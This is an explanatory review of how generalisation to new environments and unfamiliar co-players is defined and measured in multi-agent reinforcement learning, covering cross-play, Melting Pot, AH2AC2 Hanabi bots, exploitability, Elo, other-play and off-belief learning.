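Suppose a kitchen robot scores 100 with its training partner and 38 with a new partner who works so slowly that no cook could score more than 40 with them. The robot's gap is 62 points, yet it achieved 95% of what was possible. A second robot falls from 100 to 60 with a fast partner with whom 100 was possible. Its gap is only 40, but it wasted all 40 of those points. If the shortfall is the difference between the best possible score and the actual one, the gap splits into two parts:

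Gap = (best in training − best in test) + (shortfall in test − shortfall in training).

This is 60 + 2 for the first robot and 0 + 40 for the second. Only the second number in each sum reflects how well the robot generalised.

The best possible score is rarely known. Raghu and colleagues chose their game of attackers and defenders partly because it has a known perfect strategy, so any loss from a winnable position must come from the defender's mistakes. In other games, developers can train a new agent specifically for the test conditions, as Witty and colleagues did with their altered versions of Amidar, but the new agent's score is only a lower bound on the best possible score.

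The "best possible" score can also mean two things. In an example from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), two players who cannot communicate must pick the same card out of five. As in the lever game, players settle on a favourite card during training, and the favourite can differ between training runs. Suppose an agent scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and each card is the favourite of a fifth of its partners. If the agent were told each partner's favourite, it could score 1 every time. Without that information, it will average 0.2 whatever it does. An average of 0.2 is therefore far below the best possible score if we assume the agent could have had this information, and equal to it if we assume it couldn't.

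### Co-players that adapt

A photograph stays the same whatever label the program gives it, but a co-player may respond to what the agent does. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, illustrate the consequences with a game that Alice and Bob play over and over. Alice's payoffs are:

| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
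|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays 1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice plays 2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob may be one of two people. The first Bob plays 1 for as long as Alice does, but switches to 3 for good if she ever plays 2. The second Bob plays 2 for as long as Alice does, but switches to 3 for good if she ever plays 1. If Alice knew which Bob she had, she could earn 2 in every round. Because she doesn't, her opening move will be wrong for one of them, and from then on she can earn only 1 per round with him. The best she can do is toss a coin at the start, for an average of 1.5 with either Bob.

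Whether Alice did badly depends on the measure. Suppose she opens with 2 against the first Bob. External regret, a common measure, compares her score with what another strategy would have earned against the moves Bob actually made. Always playing 1 would have gained her 2 points in the first round and nothing afterwards, so her average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Adaptive regret accounts for how Bob would have moved in response. If Alice had always played 1, she would have earned 2 per round instead of 1, so her average regret does not shrink towards zero. Tests that replay recordings of human players have the same flaw as external regret, because a recording does not change when the agent behaves differently.

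Few partners punish a mistake forever, so Loftin and Oliehoek also consider "open-ended" partners, with whom no early mistake has a permanent effect. If Alice commits to one action for good, her long-run average payoff will be the same whatever happened before. Bob is open-ended if he always plays the best reply to the average of Alice's past moves. But if she has played action 1 for 1,000 rounds, he will not switch until she has played action 2 for more than 1,000. If she tries action 2 for 500 rounds, she will earn nothing in those rounds and may wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

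Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no learning algorithm does well with every open-ended partner. In their proof, Alice and Bob each choose one of N actions, where N is at least 3, and Alice earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For any algorithm Alice might use, there is an open-ended Bob with whom her average payoff falls short of that of the best fixed action by an amount that can be arbitrarily close to

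½ · ((N − 2) / N)².

This is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows. In the proof, Bob keeps increasing how long Alice would have to repeat one action before his behaviour settled. A real partner who wants the team to succeed would be unlikely to do that, and Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt rationally towards the shared goal. A definition of generalisation to adaptive co-players must therefore specify how they learn as well as how they act.

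### Changing teams and conflicting rewards

The number of agents may change as well. A network with inputs for three teammates cannot run with four unless its designers planned for it. *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Mahajan, Samvelyan et al., 2022) adds that the number of possible teams grows combinatorially. With ten types of robot, there are 2,002 possible teams of five and 92,378 teams of ten, so even a large training set covers only a small fraction of the possible teams.

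In mixed-motive games, researchers must also decide whose return to measure. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Chen and colleagues use, two players who cooperate earn 3 each and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Suppose two agents each meet a new co-player who always cooperates. The first agent also cooperates, so it earns 3 and the pair earns 6. The second defects, so it earns 5 and the pair earns 5. Which agent did better depends on whether researchers measure the agent's own return or the pair's.

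Averaging scores across tasks is also a choice. An agent that scores 90 on nine tasks and 0 on the tenth has a higher average (81) than an agent that scores 75 on all ten. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the goal could instead be never to fail a task, which would favour the second agent. They consider the range of possible objectives largely unexplored.

### Compatibility is a property of the algorithm

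Developers can measure a classifier's error rate without knowing how it was trained, but they need that knowledge to measure a policy's compatibility with policies from other training runs. Suppose algorithm A settles on one of the five cards at random in each run, while algorithm B always settles on the first card in the list, which is green. One run of A may produce "always green", the same policy that B produces. Yet agents from separate runs of A match only 20% of the time, while agents from separate runs of B always match. Developers can't detect this difference by inspecting the policy, because it depends on what other runs would have produced.

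For this reason *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) defines cross-play scores for a learning algorithm, or for a pair of different algorithms. For a single algorithm 𝒜 and two players, one can write

J(𝒜) = E[ U(π₁, π₂′) ],

where π₁ is player 1's policy from one run of 𝒜, π₂′ is player 2's policy from another, and the average is over independent pairs of runs.

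Researchers disagree about which partners should count when measuring generalisation. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), cross-play partners come from the same method with different random seeds. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) traces this restriction to the original definition of zero-shot coordination, and notes that later work also includes human players and agents trained by other methods. Algorithm B coordinates perfectly under the narrow definition, but its agents match partners from algorithm A only 20% of the time.

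### What theory can guarantee

Some guarantees do exist for new partners in a familiar environment. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* adapts the supervised bound by replacing photographs with partners. If a robot has trained with N partners from some fixed distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average cost with new partners from that distribution is at most

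training cost + √[ (KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N ],

where costs range from 0 to 1. KL now measures how far the robot's estimates of its partner's strategy and habits have moved from a fixed starting point. The derivation assumes that the robot has stopped learning and that its policy is deterministic. Partners may react to the robot from one round to the next, provided that their ways of reacting also come from the fixed distribution. This does not contradict the impossibility result of Loftin and Oliehoek, in which Bob can be the worst possible partner for Alice's particular algorithm.

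N is the number of partners, not games, so a million games with the same 40 people still give N = 40. With KL = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound allows the cost with new partners to exceed the training cost by up to 0.54 after training with 10 partners, and by up to 0.29 after training with 40. Reducing this gap to 0.05 would take about 1,700 partners. Assuming a fixed distribution is reasonable for partners from independent runs of one algorithm, but volunteers in a laboratory may differ from the people who will use the robot.

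*Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) bounds the losses of an agent that must work out during play what its team is doing. The bound is relative to an agent with any fixed set of beliefs about a list of candidate tasks, so it guarantees little if no task on the list resembles the real one.

*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) shows what a fixed set of recorded games must contain for agents to learn from it in a zero-sum game. In the following game, the row player wants a high number and the column player wants a low one. The recordings include three of the four combinations of moves, any number of times, but never the fourth.

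| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **a₂** | unknown | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is a₁ against b₁ if the unknown number is 0, and a₂ against b₂ if it is 1. More data on the other three combinations cannot settle which it is, even though both possible equilibria appear in the recordings. A single agent can learn the best policy from data that cover only that policy. Cui and Du prove that with two players, the data must show each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy the other might use, and that such data are sufficient. Raghu and colleagues' defenders had not seen this variety because they trained only against an attacker that played perfectly.

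Mahajan and colleagues prove bounds for changes to a team. They describe each agent by a list of d capabilities, such as speed and accuracy, and assume that rewards and dynamics depend linearly on these. If a team replaces agent i with another whose capabilities differ by at most ε, the best achievable return changes by at most

(s + γ · d · V) · aᵢ · ε / (γ(1 − γ)),

where aᵢ is the agent's share of influence on the outcome, s depends on the size of the rewards, and V is half the highest return the new team can expect from any state. There are similar bounds for adding or removing an agent and for using one team's best policy with another team.

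The formula makes intuitive sense, because replacing an agent with little influence by a similar one should change little. But the bound it gives can be too large to be useful. For example, a team might have five equally influential robots with three capabilities each, γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and a highest return of 50. Replacing one robot with another that differs by 0.1 then gives a bound of at least 150 points, although no team could earn more than 100. The theorems also concern what agents are able to do and assume that the whole team follows one joint policy, so they don't cover a capable newcomer with different conventions.

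The most recent result concerns new environments. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, bound the regret, or shortfall from the best possible return, of a team that has trained on several tasks and then meets a new one. They make three assumptions:

- All tasks use the same state and action spaces and start in the same way.
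- On every training task, the team's return is within ε of the best possible.
- Tasks have a distance d between them, and for every policy, the returns on two tasks differ by at most L times their distance.

If r is the distance from the new task to the nearest training task, then

regret ≤ ε + 2 · L · r.

The proof has three steps. The policy that would be best on the new task loses at most L · r when it moves to the nearest training task. On that task, it beats the trained team by at most ε. The trained team then loses at most another L · r when it moves from there to the new task. Suppose d is the difference in shelf-block height, L is 3 points and ε is 4. If the nearest training warehouse is two squares shorter than the new one, the regret is at most 4 + 2 × 3 × 2 = 16 points. More varied training tasks reduce r, while more data from the same tasks can reduce only ε.

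Most of the difficulty comes from the third assumption, which must hold for every policy, including brittle ones. Filling in a single line segment ruined the score of Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent, so L would have to be enormous unless the distance between the original and altered games is large. Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when tasks differ by abrupt structural changes. They also give conditions under which it holds, but L then contains the factor γ / (1 − γ)², which is 9,900 for γ = 0.99. With that value, the bound exceeds the highest possible return once the two tasks' transition probabilities differ by slightly more than half a percentage point. The true distance is also impractical to calculate, so the researchers estimated it from simple features such as the numbers of shelves and robots.

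In this work, one policy controls the whole team, so the theorem applies to new environments with familiar co-players. Counting the co-player as part of the task would extend the theorem to new partners, but the bound would be useless for the partners that cause the most trouble. If a new partner swerves right where the old one swerved left, the next state is certain to be different, so the difference between the two tasks' transition probabilities is as large as it can be.

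### Is a stated test distribution definition enough?

Because there is no general definition of generalisation, Kirk and colleagues recommend that researchers choose a specific type of problem, such as visual distractions or rare rewards, and compare agents by their performance on it. They would use the generalisation gap only as a secondary measure, for example to separate agents with similar test scores. They wrote about single agents, but the argument also applies to several. Supervised learning has no definition of generalisation that works for every test distribution either. If researchers state which environments and co-players they will use, how the co-players learn, and whose return counts, every policy has a definite expected score. For example, "always rock" can earn +0.4 against one stated population and −0.4 against another without contradiction.

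Stating the distribution also makes it possible to compare agents on the same test without knowing the best possible score. That maximum is the same for every agent, so the agent with the highest score has the smallest shortfall. The maximum matters only for judging how good a score is or for comparing results from different tests.

This argument is convincing as a matter of definition, but it leaves open how to choose the distribution. Developers of a photograph classifier can often sample the photographs that people upload, whereas developers of a warehouse robot cannot sample robots that other companies have yet to build. The population may also change in response to the agent, as when a player learned the winning strategy against KataGo from an adversary's games. Kirk and colleagues themselves note that benchmark tasks in reinforcement learning often differ greatly from the tasks people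 eventually want to use it for. The self-play Hanabi agent of Hu and colleagues scored more than twice as much with partners that differed only in their random seed as it did with people. Both scores are correct for their populations, but only the score with people would help someone building a Hanabi partner for people.

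## How is generalisation measured in practice?

To test agents on a stated distribution, researchers choose specific environments and co-players, run the games and score the results. Testing on new environments is fairly routine. Researchers keep some levels out of training, as in CoinRun, and test the agents on those. New co-players take more work because someone has to create them.

### Melting Pot

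*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced a benchmark that tests agents with unfamiliar co-players. Developers can train their agents in the test environment for as long as they like, but the agents meet the test's co-players only in the test. In Melting Pot, the substrate is the environment without its inhabitants (the map, objects and rules). The focal population is the agents under test, and the background population is their unfamiliar co-players. Each test scenario combines a substrate with a background population. The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios for two to sixteen players, including competitive, cooperative and mixed-motive games.

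The main measure is the focal per-capita return. If m of the players are focal, it is

(1/m) · Σ E[Rᵢ],

where Rᵢ is player i's total reward and the sum runs over the focal players only. In the substrate Clean Up, for example, players earn rewards by harvesting berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. If five focal agents earn 10, 10, 20, 30 and 30 points, their per-capita return is 20, whatever the background agents earn.

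Scenarios differ in how many of the players are focal:

- In resident mode, focal agents are in the majority. The test is whether their way of working together survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, background agents are in the majority, and the visitors may have to adopt local customs. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, describe a scenario in which four agents who prefer red berries join twelve who plant green ones. Berries ripen faster when most of them are the same colour, so the visitors have to accept green.
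- In universalisation mode, copies of a single focal agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

Leibo and colleagues justify the first two modes with the example of a self-driving car maker, which cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Universalisation does not test generalisation, because it involves no unfamiliar agents, but it helps to diagnose failures. In one substrate, for example, players have to keep two cycles of chemical reactions running. Agents trained with the OPRE algorithm did well there in training and in the other scenarios, but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Some of them had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

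The background agents, or bots, also learn by reinforcement learning, but their designers choose what to reward. A designer chooses a behaviour, rewards the events that make it up and, if necessary, links several learned behaviours with a short script. For example, one bot in Clean Up cleans the river only while others are cleaning. The designers then watch each bot for 10 to 30 episodes and reject those that do not behave as intended.

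For their 2021 results, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, for a billion steps per agent. They also trained prosocial versions, which shared rewards so that each agent learned to raise the group's average return. In Stag Hunt, where cooperating together earns the highest reward but is risky if the other player does not cooperate, prosocial A3C and OPRE agents scored about as well as their selfish counterparts in training, but closer to an agent that acts at random in the test scenarios. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. The same happened in Bach or Stravinsky, where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

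Selfish agents did better than prosocial agents on average across the suite, but in Clean Up only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Background agents usually earned more when prosocial agents were present, but the focal per-capita return does not include this benefit.

Each of these results came from one training run per substrate. *Melting Pot 2.0*, which has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and lets players have different roles, used three runs. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they did best in Stag Hunt. Among the algorithms, V-MPO had come first and A3C last in 2021, but a revised A3C now came first. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason for the change is a component that rescales rewards, which only V-MPO had used in 2021. The scenarios and the training set-up had changed too, so we can't conclude much about the algorithms in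 general from either ranking.

### What a normalised score hides

Returns in different games are not comparable, so Melting Pot converts them to a scale from 0 for the worst agent in a scenario to 1 for the best:

score = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst).

This scale is meant to run from the score of an agent that acts at random to the score of the exploiter, the only agent allowed to train directly on the test scenario. A score of 0.8 should then mean that an agent achieved most of what was possible with these co-players.

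The scale is misleading if either marker is in the wrong place. Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which an exploiter did no better than the random agent, usually because the bots made the task too hard to learn from scratch. In such scenarios, the best tested agent may score 1 even if it performs poorly. In one set of kitchen scenarios, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the competent bots' way, while the trained agents interfered with them.

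In the game Coins, selfish agents earn about zero and cooperative ones much more, but the random agent earns a large negative return. Suppose the random agent earns −100, the best tested agent earns 2 and another earns 0. Normalised between the random and best returns, the agent that earns 0 scores 100/102, or 98%, even if cooperation would have earned 100. None of the agents that Agapiou and colleagues trained had learned to cooperate in Coins, yet their normalised scores were high.

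### The Melting Pot contest

A public contest in 2023 tested how well the measure works when people compete on it. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used four substrates and 51 held-out scenarios. Eight teams beat the best agents from *Melting Pot 2.0*. The winner wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training its agents, and improved the rules by watching where they failed.

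High scores often came at the expense of the background agents. In one recording, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then shared its territory. The organisers wanted to reward cooperation, but the ranking counted only focal returns. The top two teams also did very well in a few substrates and badly in the others, which was not visible in the average over all scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked the teams separately on each substrate and also measured the welfare of all the agents.

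Teams also got some information about the held-out scenarios. For ten days before the final, they could submit agents, see their scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and make changes. They never saw the bots, but they could tune their agents to the scores. The organisers also suspected that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes their next contest, which used language-model agents.

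Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed 26 submissions to find out which abilities lay behind the scores. The organisers had labelled each of the 51 scenarios with the demands it made, such as following a convention or returning favours. The analysis kept seven of the 16 labels. For each submission, it estimated the probability θⱼ of having the ability that demand j requires, and a base chance ρ of doing well where a demand is absent. The predicted score for a scenario is the product of seven factors, one per demand:

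- θⱼ if the scenario makes demand j
- ρ if it does not.

For example, if ρ = 0.95, a submission should score 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario that makes none of the demands. If a scenario requires convention-following and reciprocity, and the submission's θ values for these are 0.4 and 0.5, the predicted score falls to 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.15.

The highest-scoring submissions had clearly higher base chances, so they did especially well where cooperation was not needed. They were stronger in some of the seven abilities, but some lower-ranked submissions were better at following conventions, reciprocating and dealing with prosocial newcomers. Higher- and lower-ranked submissions differed little in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure. Several submissions with learned policies showed the same pattern, so hand-written rules were not the only cause.

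These profiles are rough. The labels for time pressure, partner choice and ostracism applied to exactly the same scenarios, so their effects cannot be separated. Tešić and colleagues also kept only demands that went with lower scores, so the profiles omit any kind of cooperation that the leading submissions handled well. For several submissions, the labels predicted the scores poorly. Still, the analysis shows that a high average score in a test of cooperation can come mostly from scenarios that require little cooperation.

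### Cross-play between training runs

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs of the same algorithm. The results can be shown in a joint-policy-correlation matrix, which gives the score for each pairing. Cross-play takes little extra work because it needs no specially built co-players. According to Chirra and colleagues, it is still the main way to compare methods for coordinating with unfamiliar partners, but a high cross-play score is necessary rather than sufficient for such coordination.

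Hanabi shows why it is not sufficient. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) raised cross-play scores by changing a single training setting. Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness to the return, so that the agent maximises

return + c · H, with H = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

The entropy H is zero if the agent always picks the same action and highest if it picks all actions equally often. The paper proves that if c is large enough, every training run ends with the same policy, so cross-play scores equal self-play scores. The proof covers policies stored as tables, but the value of c also made a large difference to neural networks. After training, the agents can switch to always taking their most probable action, which often recovers the return they lost by acting randomly.

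Players can score the same with every partner and still score poorly. In the lever game, a large enough c would make both players pull each lever about 10% of the time. They would then score about 0.1 with any partner from any run, far below the 0.9 that two players can earn by both choosing the odd lever out.

In Hanabi the method works very well by its own measure. Chirra and colleagues tested agents trained this way, and agents trained in other ways, by pairing them with two kinds of bot that stand in for people. One kind learned from records of human games. The other, the Will-Hanabi bot, follows conventions that human players use. The table gives average scores out of 25.

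| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, original version | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, newer version | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

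Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, which discourages private codes.

High entropy added almost nine points in cross-play but did not clearly help with either kind of bot. The drop from 13.60 to 11.64 may be due to chance, since there were only four agents per method and the self-play average has a standard error of 1.54. Agents from different high-entropy runs evidently agree on how to play, but not on the way people play. Cross-play also gives the wrong ranking for anyone who wants a human-like partner. The original version of off-belief learning comes third of the four methods in cross-play but first, by almost five points, with the bots trained on human games.

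The low scores with the Will-Hanabi bot are not due to weak play by the bot. It averages 21.05 with a copy of itself, and policies that language models wrote from a description of its conventions averaged up to 20.25 with it.

As a rule of thumb, it is reasonable to treat good cross-play as necessary for working well with people. If agents from two runs both work well with the same people, they probably share those people's conventions and can work with each other. But there could be exceptions, such as an agent that always waits for its partner to act and then adapts. It might work very well with a decisive person, but two such agents could wait for each other forever.

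### Stand-ins for human partners

The bots trained on human games come from the AH2AC2 benchmark, which Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built because tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025). The team collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi community and trained networks to imitate the players.

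Imitation alone produced fragile partners, because the networks did not know what to do in situations missing from the records. A Hanabi team scores zero if it makes three mistakes, and copies of the imitators scored zero in 11–18% of two-player games and 66–76% of three-player games. The researchers therefore trained the imitators further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play. The training minimised

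(1 − λ) · L_RL + λ · KL(imitator ‖ bot),

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and KL measures how far the bot's move probabilities differ from those of the original imitator. With λ = 0 the bot would be free to invent its own conventions, and with λ = 1 it would only imitate. The resulting bots scored zero in fewer than 1% of games.

To check that the bots still played like people, Dizdarević and colleagues tested how well they predicted moves in unseen human games. In two-player games, the bots' first choice matched the human's move 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points below the imitators' rate. Several moves are often sensible in Hanabi, and the human's move was among the bots' top four 95% of the time. The bots also gave hints about as often as people did.

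AH2AC2 is harder to tune against than a public set of test agents. The bots run on the organisers' server, and participants have to register an experiment in advance. They then get a single run of 1,000 games. They may train on 3,079 of the human games, while the rest stay private. The first results for two players were:

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
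| Trained with an imitator | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitator of the released games | 2.12 | 0 |
| The bots themselves | 22.76 | 23 |

The other-play agent and the fictitious co-play agent have almost the same mean, but their medians differ by three points. Half of the other-play agent's games ended with 19 points or more, so its mean must be low because many of the rest went very badly, which a person choosing a partner would probably want to know.

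Scores can also differ between studies that use the same benchmark. Ordinary self-play scored 10.16 here, with an agent from one training run, and 13.60 in the study by Chirra and colleagues, with agents from four runs. A difference of three points between two methods could therefore be due to luck in training alone.

Dizdarević and colleagues consider play with people the ultimate check on the AH2AC2 bots, but no published test has done this yet. The bots also represent only players who use H-group conventions, a shared collection of strategies that players learn and combine, because everyone in the records used them. The Will-Hanabi bot follows the beginners' level of the same conventions, yet the original off-belief agents scored 19.70 with the AH2AC2 bots and 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Perhaps the AH2AC2 bots tolerate a partner who ignores the conventions, while the Will-Hanabi bot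 interprets every hint according to them. Real players could resemble either. Many of the board game club members who played with Hu and colleagues' agents may never have heard of H-group conventions, which would make them a third kind of partner.

### Who chooses the held-out population?

Researchers build a held-out population by choosing which unfamiliar partners they consider important to test. Many vary the random seeds, network designs, algorithms and the stage of training at which they save an agent. Chirra and colleagues object that a varied, unseen population is not necessarily similar to the partners an agent will meet in the real world, so they used only two kinds of human-like bot.

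Melting Pot uses bots to test specific skills. For example, a bot that cleans only when others do may not resemble any real partner, but it shows whether an agent can start and sustain cooperation with someone who reciprocates. A population of such bots can reveal a specific weakness, but an agent's average score across them does not predict its performance with real partners, because the designers chose how many tests to include for each skill. Records of human play are closer to a sample of real partners, though only of the people who were recorded.

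A test population also has to stay held out. Melting Pot's standard scenarios are public, so the benchmark depends on researchers not training on them. Even honest researchers may keep the version of a method that happens to do best on the test. A private server with a limited number of games, as in AH2AC2, makes this harder, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the bots for flaws.

### Exploitability and Elo

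In competitive games, researchers can ask how an agent does against the worst opponent it could face or against a pool of typical ones. Exploitability measures the worst case. In a two-player zero-sum game,

exploitability(π) = v − min over σ of U(π, σ),

where v is the return that perfect play guarantees, and U(π, σ) is the return of policy π against opponent σ. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. A player who picks rock 60% of the time and the other two 20% each loses 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points per round to an opponent who always plays paper, so the exploitability is 0.4. For "always rock" it is 1, and for a player who picks each option a third of the time it is 0.

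The minimum covers every possible opponent, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a game like Go. Researchers instead train an adversary, as they did against KataGo, or search for situations the agent handles badly, as MADRID does. If they find no weakness, the agent may be sound or the search may have been too weak. Agapiou and colleagues had this problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players collect items on a map. An exploiter trained with their revised A3C did no better than random against the bots in five scenarios, but one trained with OPRE did well against the same bots.

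Low exploitability also does not guarantee success against ordinary opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing uniformly at random has zero exploitability, but it only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, summarise results against a pool of opponents. Each player i has a rating rᵢ, and the predicted probability that i beats j is

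1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 to 91%. Researchers choose the ratings that best fit all the recorded games. A single number per player cannot represent cyclic results. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of games, all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts 50% for every pairing. Ratings also depend on which players are in the pool. An agent that is especially good at beating weak players gets a higher rating when the pool contains many of them.

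An agent's rank can depend on the ranking method. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) trained agents for the two-player card game Exploding Kittens and entered 50 of them in a tournament, with 500 games for every pair. It ranked them by an Elo-style rating and by the number of opponents each agent had beaten in more than half of their games. The agent with the highest rating came eighth by opponents beaten.

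The top 20 then played another tournament, with 2,000 games per pair. The same agent came second by rating but ninth by number of opponents beaten. It won an average of 64.6% of its games against the eight opponents it beat and 46.1% against the eleven it lost to. The agent rated third beat 18 of its 19 opponents, mostly by small margins. Larger wins raise the rating more, whereas counting opponents beaten treats a 51% result the same as a 70% one. A 51% result over 2,000 games could easily be chance, so counting opponents beaten is not obviously fairer.

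Ananda Kumar also found circles in 15% of groups of three among the top 20 agents in the first tournament, but equally strong agents would produce circles in 25% of groups by chance. The lower-rated agent won by a statistically significant margin in 26 of the 190 pairs, which is harder to attribute to chance, because equally strong agents would produce about five such pairs.

The order changed again when the 20 finalists each played opponents from outside the tournament: a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models. The three agents that beat the language models most often, winning about 93% of those games, had finished 16th, 17th and 20th when ranked by number of opponents beaten. They had trained against fixed opponents, rather than copies of themselves, more often than the other finalists had. Each training recipe used only one random seed, so the study is weak evidence about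 which recipe is best. The single seed doesn't affect the finding that the rankings disagree, because they all compare the same finished agents.

### What a test report should state

Ananda Kumar recommends publishing a rating, a record of opponents beaten and results against outsiders, and stating which of them supports the main claim. The problems with the other measures suggest some further items:

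- Where the test environments and co-players came from, why they matter, and whether the developers saw them or any scores on them before the final test.
- How many independent training runs there were and how much their results varied. A thousand games with one agent give a precise score for that agent, but not for the algorithm that produced it.
- Training and test scores in the game's own units, along with those of the reference agents. Readers can then see whether a normalised score of 0.9 reflects skill or a terrible random agent.
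- Results for each scenario and partner, with the median and the share of complete failures. Tešić and colleagues could analyse the contest only because its organisers had kept detailed scores.
- In mixed-motive games, what the co-players earned.
- For a claim that an agent is hard to exploit, which algorithms trained the adversaries, for how long, and what access they had to the agent.
- For a claim about people, whether any people took part, and which conventions they knew.

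## Does training with more varied partners help?

Developers can try to raise cross-play scores without changing the environment. One approach is to stop agents from making arbitrary choices, so that separate training runs produce compatible policies. Another, which PSRO used in laser tag, is to train each agent with many partners so that it learns to cope with whatever choices they make. Both can work very well, but their success depends on the new partners.

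### Other-play

Hu and colleagues designed other-play for games with known symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, the nine levers worth 1 point can be swapped with each other, but not with the lever worth 0.9. In a square room with a goal in the centre, mirroring the map is a symmetry as long as the actions "left" and "right" are swapped too.

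Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected return of two players and Φ the set of all symmetries. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ,

where φ(π₂) is player 2's policy after the relabelling. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling at the start of every training episode. Two players who both favour lever 3 then rarely meet, because player 2's "lever 3" may be any of the nine. That choice earns 1/9 on average. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so it still earns 0.9, and training now favours it.

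Other-play requires someone to list the symmetries in advance. Algorithms can search for them instead, but they find only approximate symmetries and may miss some. Other-play also assumes that the partner trained in the same way, which is not true of a human partner. Some arbitrary conventions also survive the relabelling. In Hanabi, shuffling the colours stops agents from giving "red" a private meaning, but they can still adopt a rule such as "any colour hint means discard your oldest card", because it treats all colours alike.

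### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses the source of conventions, which is the meaning agents read into each other's past actions. In one of its test games, Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, but Bob does not. She can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can then guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or take 1 point without guessing.

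In self-play, Alice and Bob agree on a code, such as "on" for a cat, and score 10 every time. Other pairs agree on the opposite code, so players from separate runs average 0. If players cannot rely on a code, their best option is for Alice to show Bob the animal, which earns 10 − 3 = 7.

Off-belief learning starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random. It trains a new policy π₁ on the assumption that π₀ chose every past action and π₁ will choose every future one. For an agent that has observed the history hᵢ, the value to maximise is

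E[ V(τ; π₁) ], with τ drawn from P(τ | hᵢ, π₀),

where τ is a complete history of the game so far, including what the agent could not see, and V(τ; π₁) is the expected return if everyone follows π₁ from then on.

A random Alice would switch the light on equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from it and takes the safe point. If she shows him the animal, he sees it whatever her reasons were. Because π₁ chooses the future actions, Alice can count on him to guess correctly, so she gives up points to show him. An older approach, training an agent with a partner that is random throughout, fails here because Alice would expect Bob to act at random even after seeing the animal, so she would end the game for 1 point.

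Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given policy π₀ and a fixed level of randomness in the new policy π₁, there is only one possible π₁. Separate training runs therefore produce the same policy, without researchers having to list the symmetries. In Hanabi, the resulting policy scored 20.92 without using any conventions.

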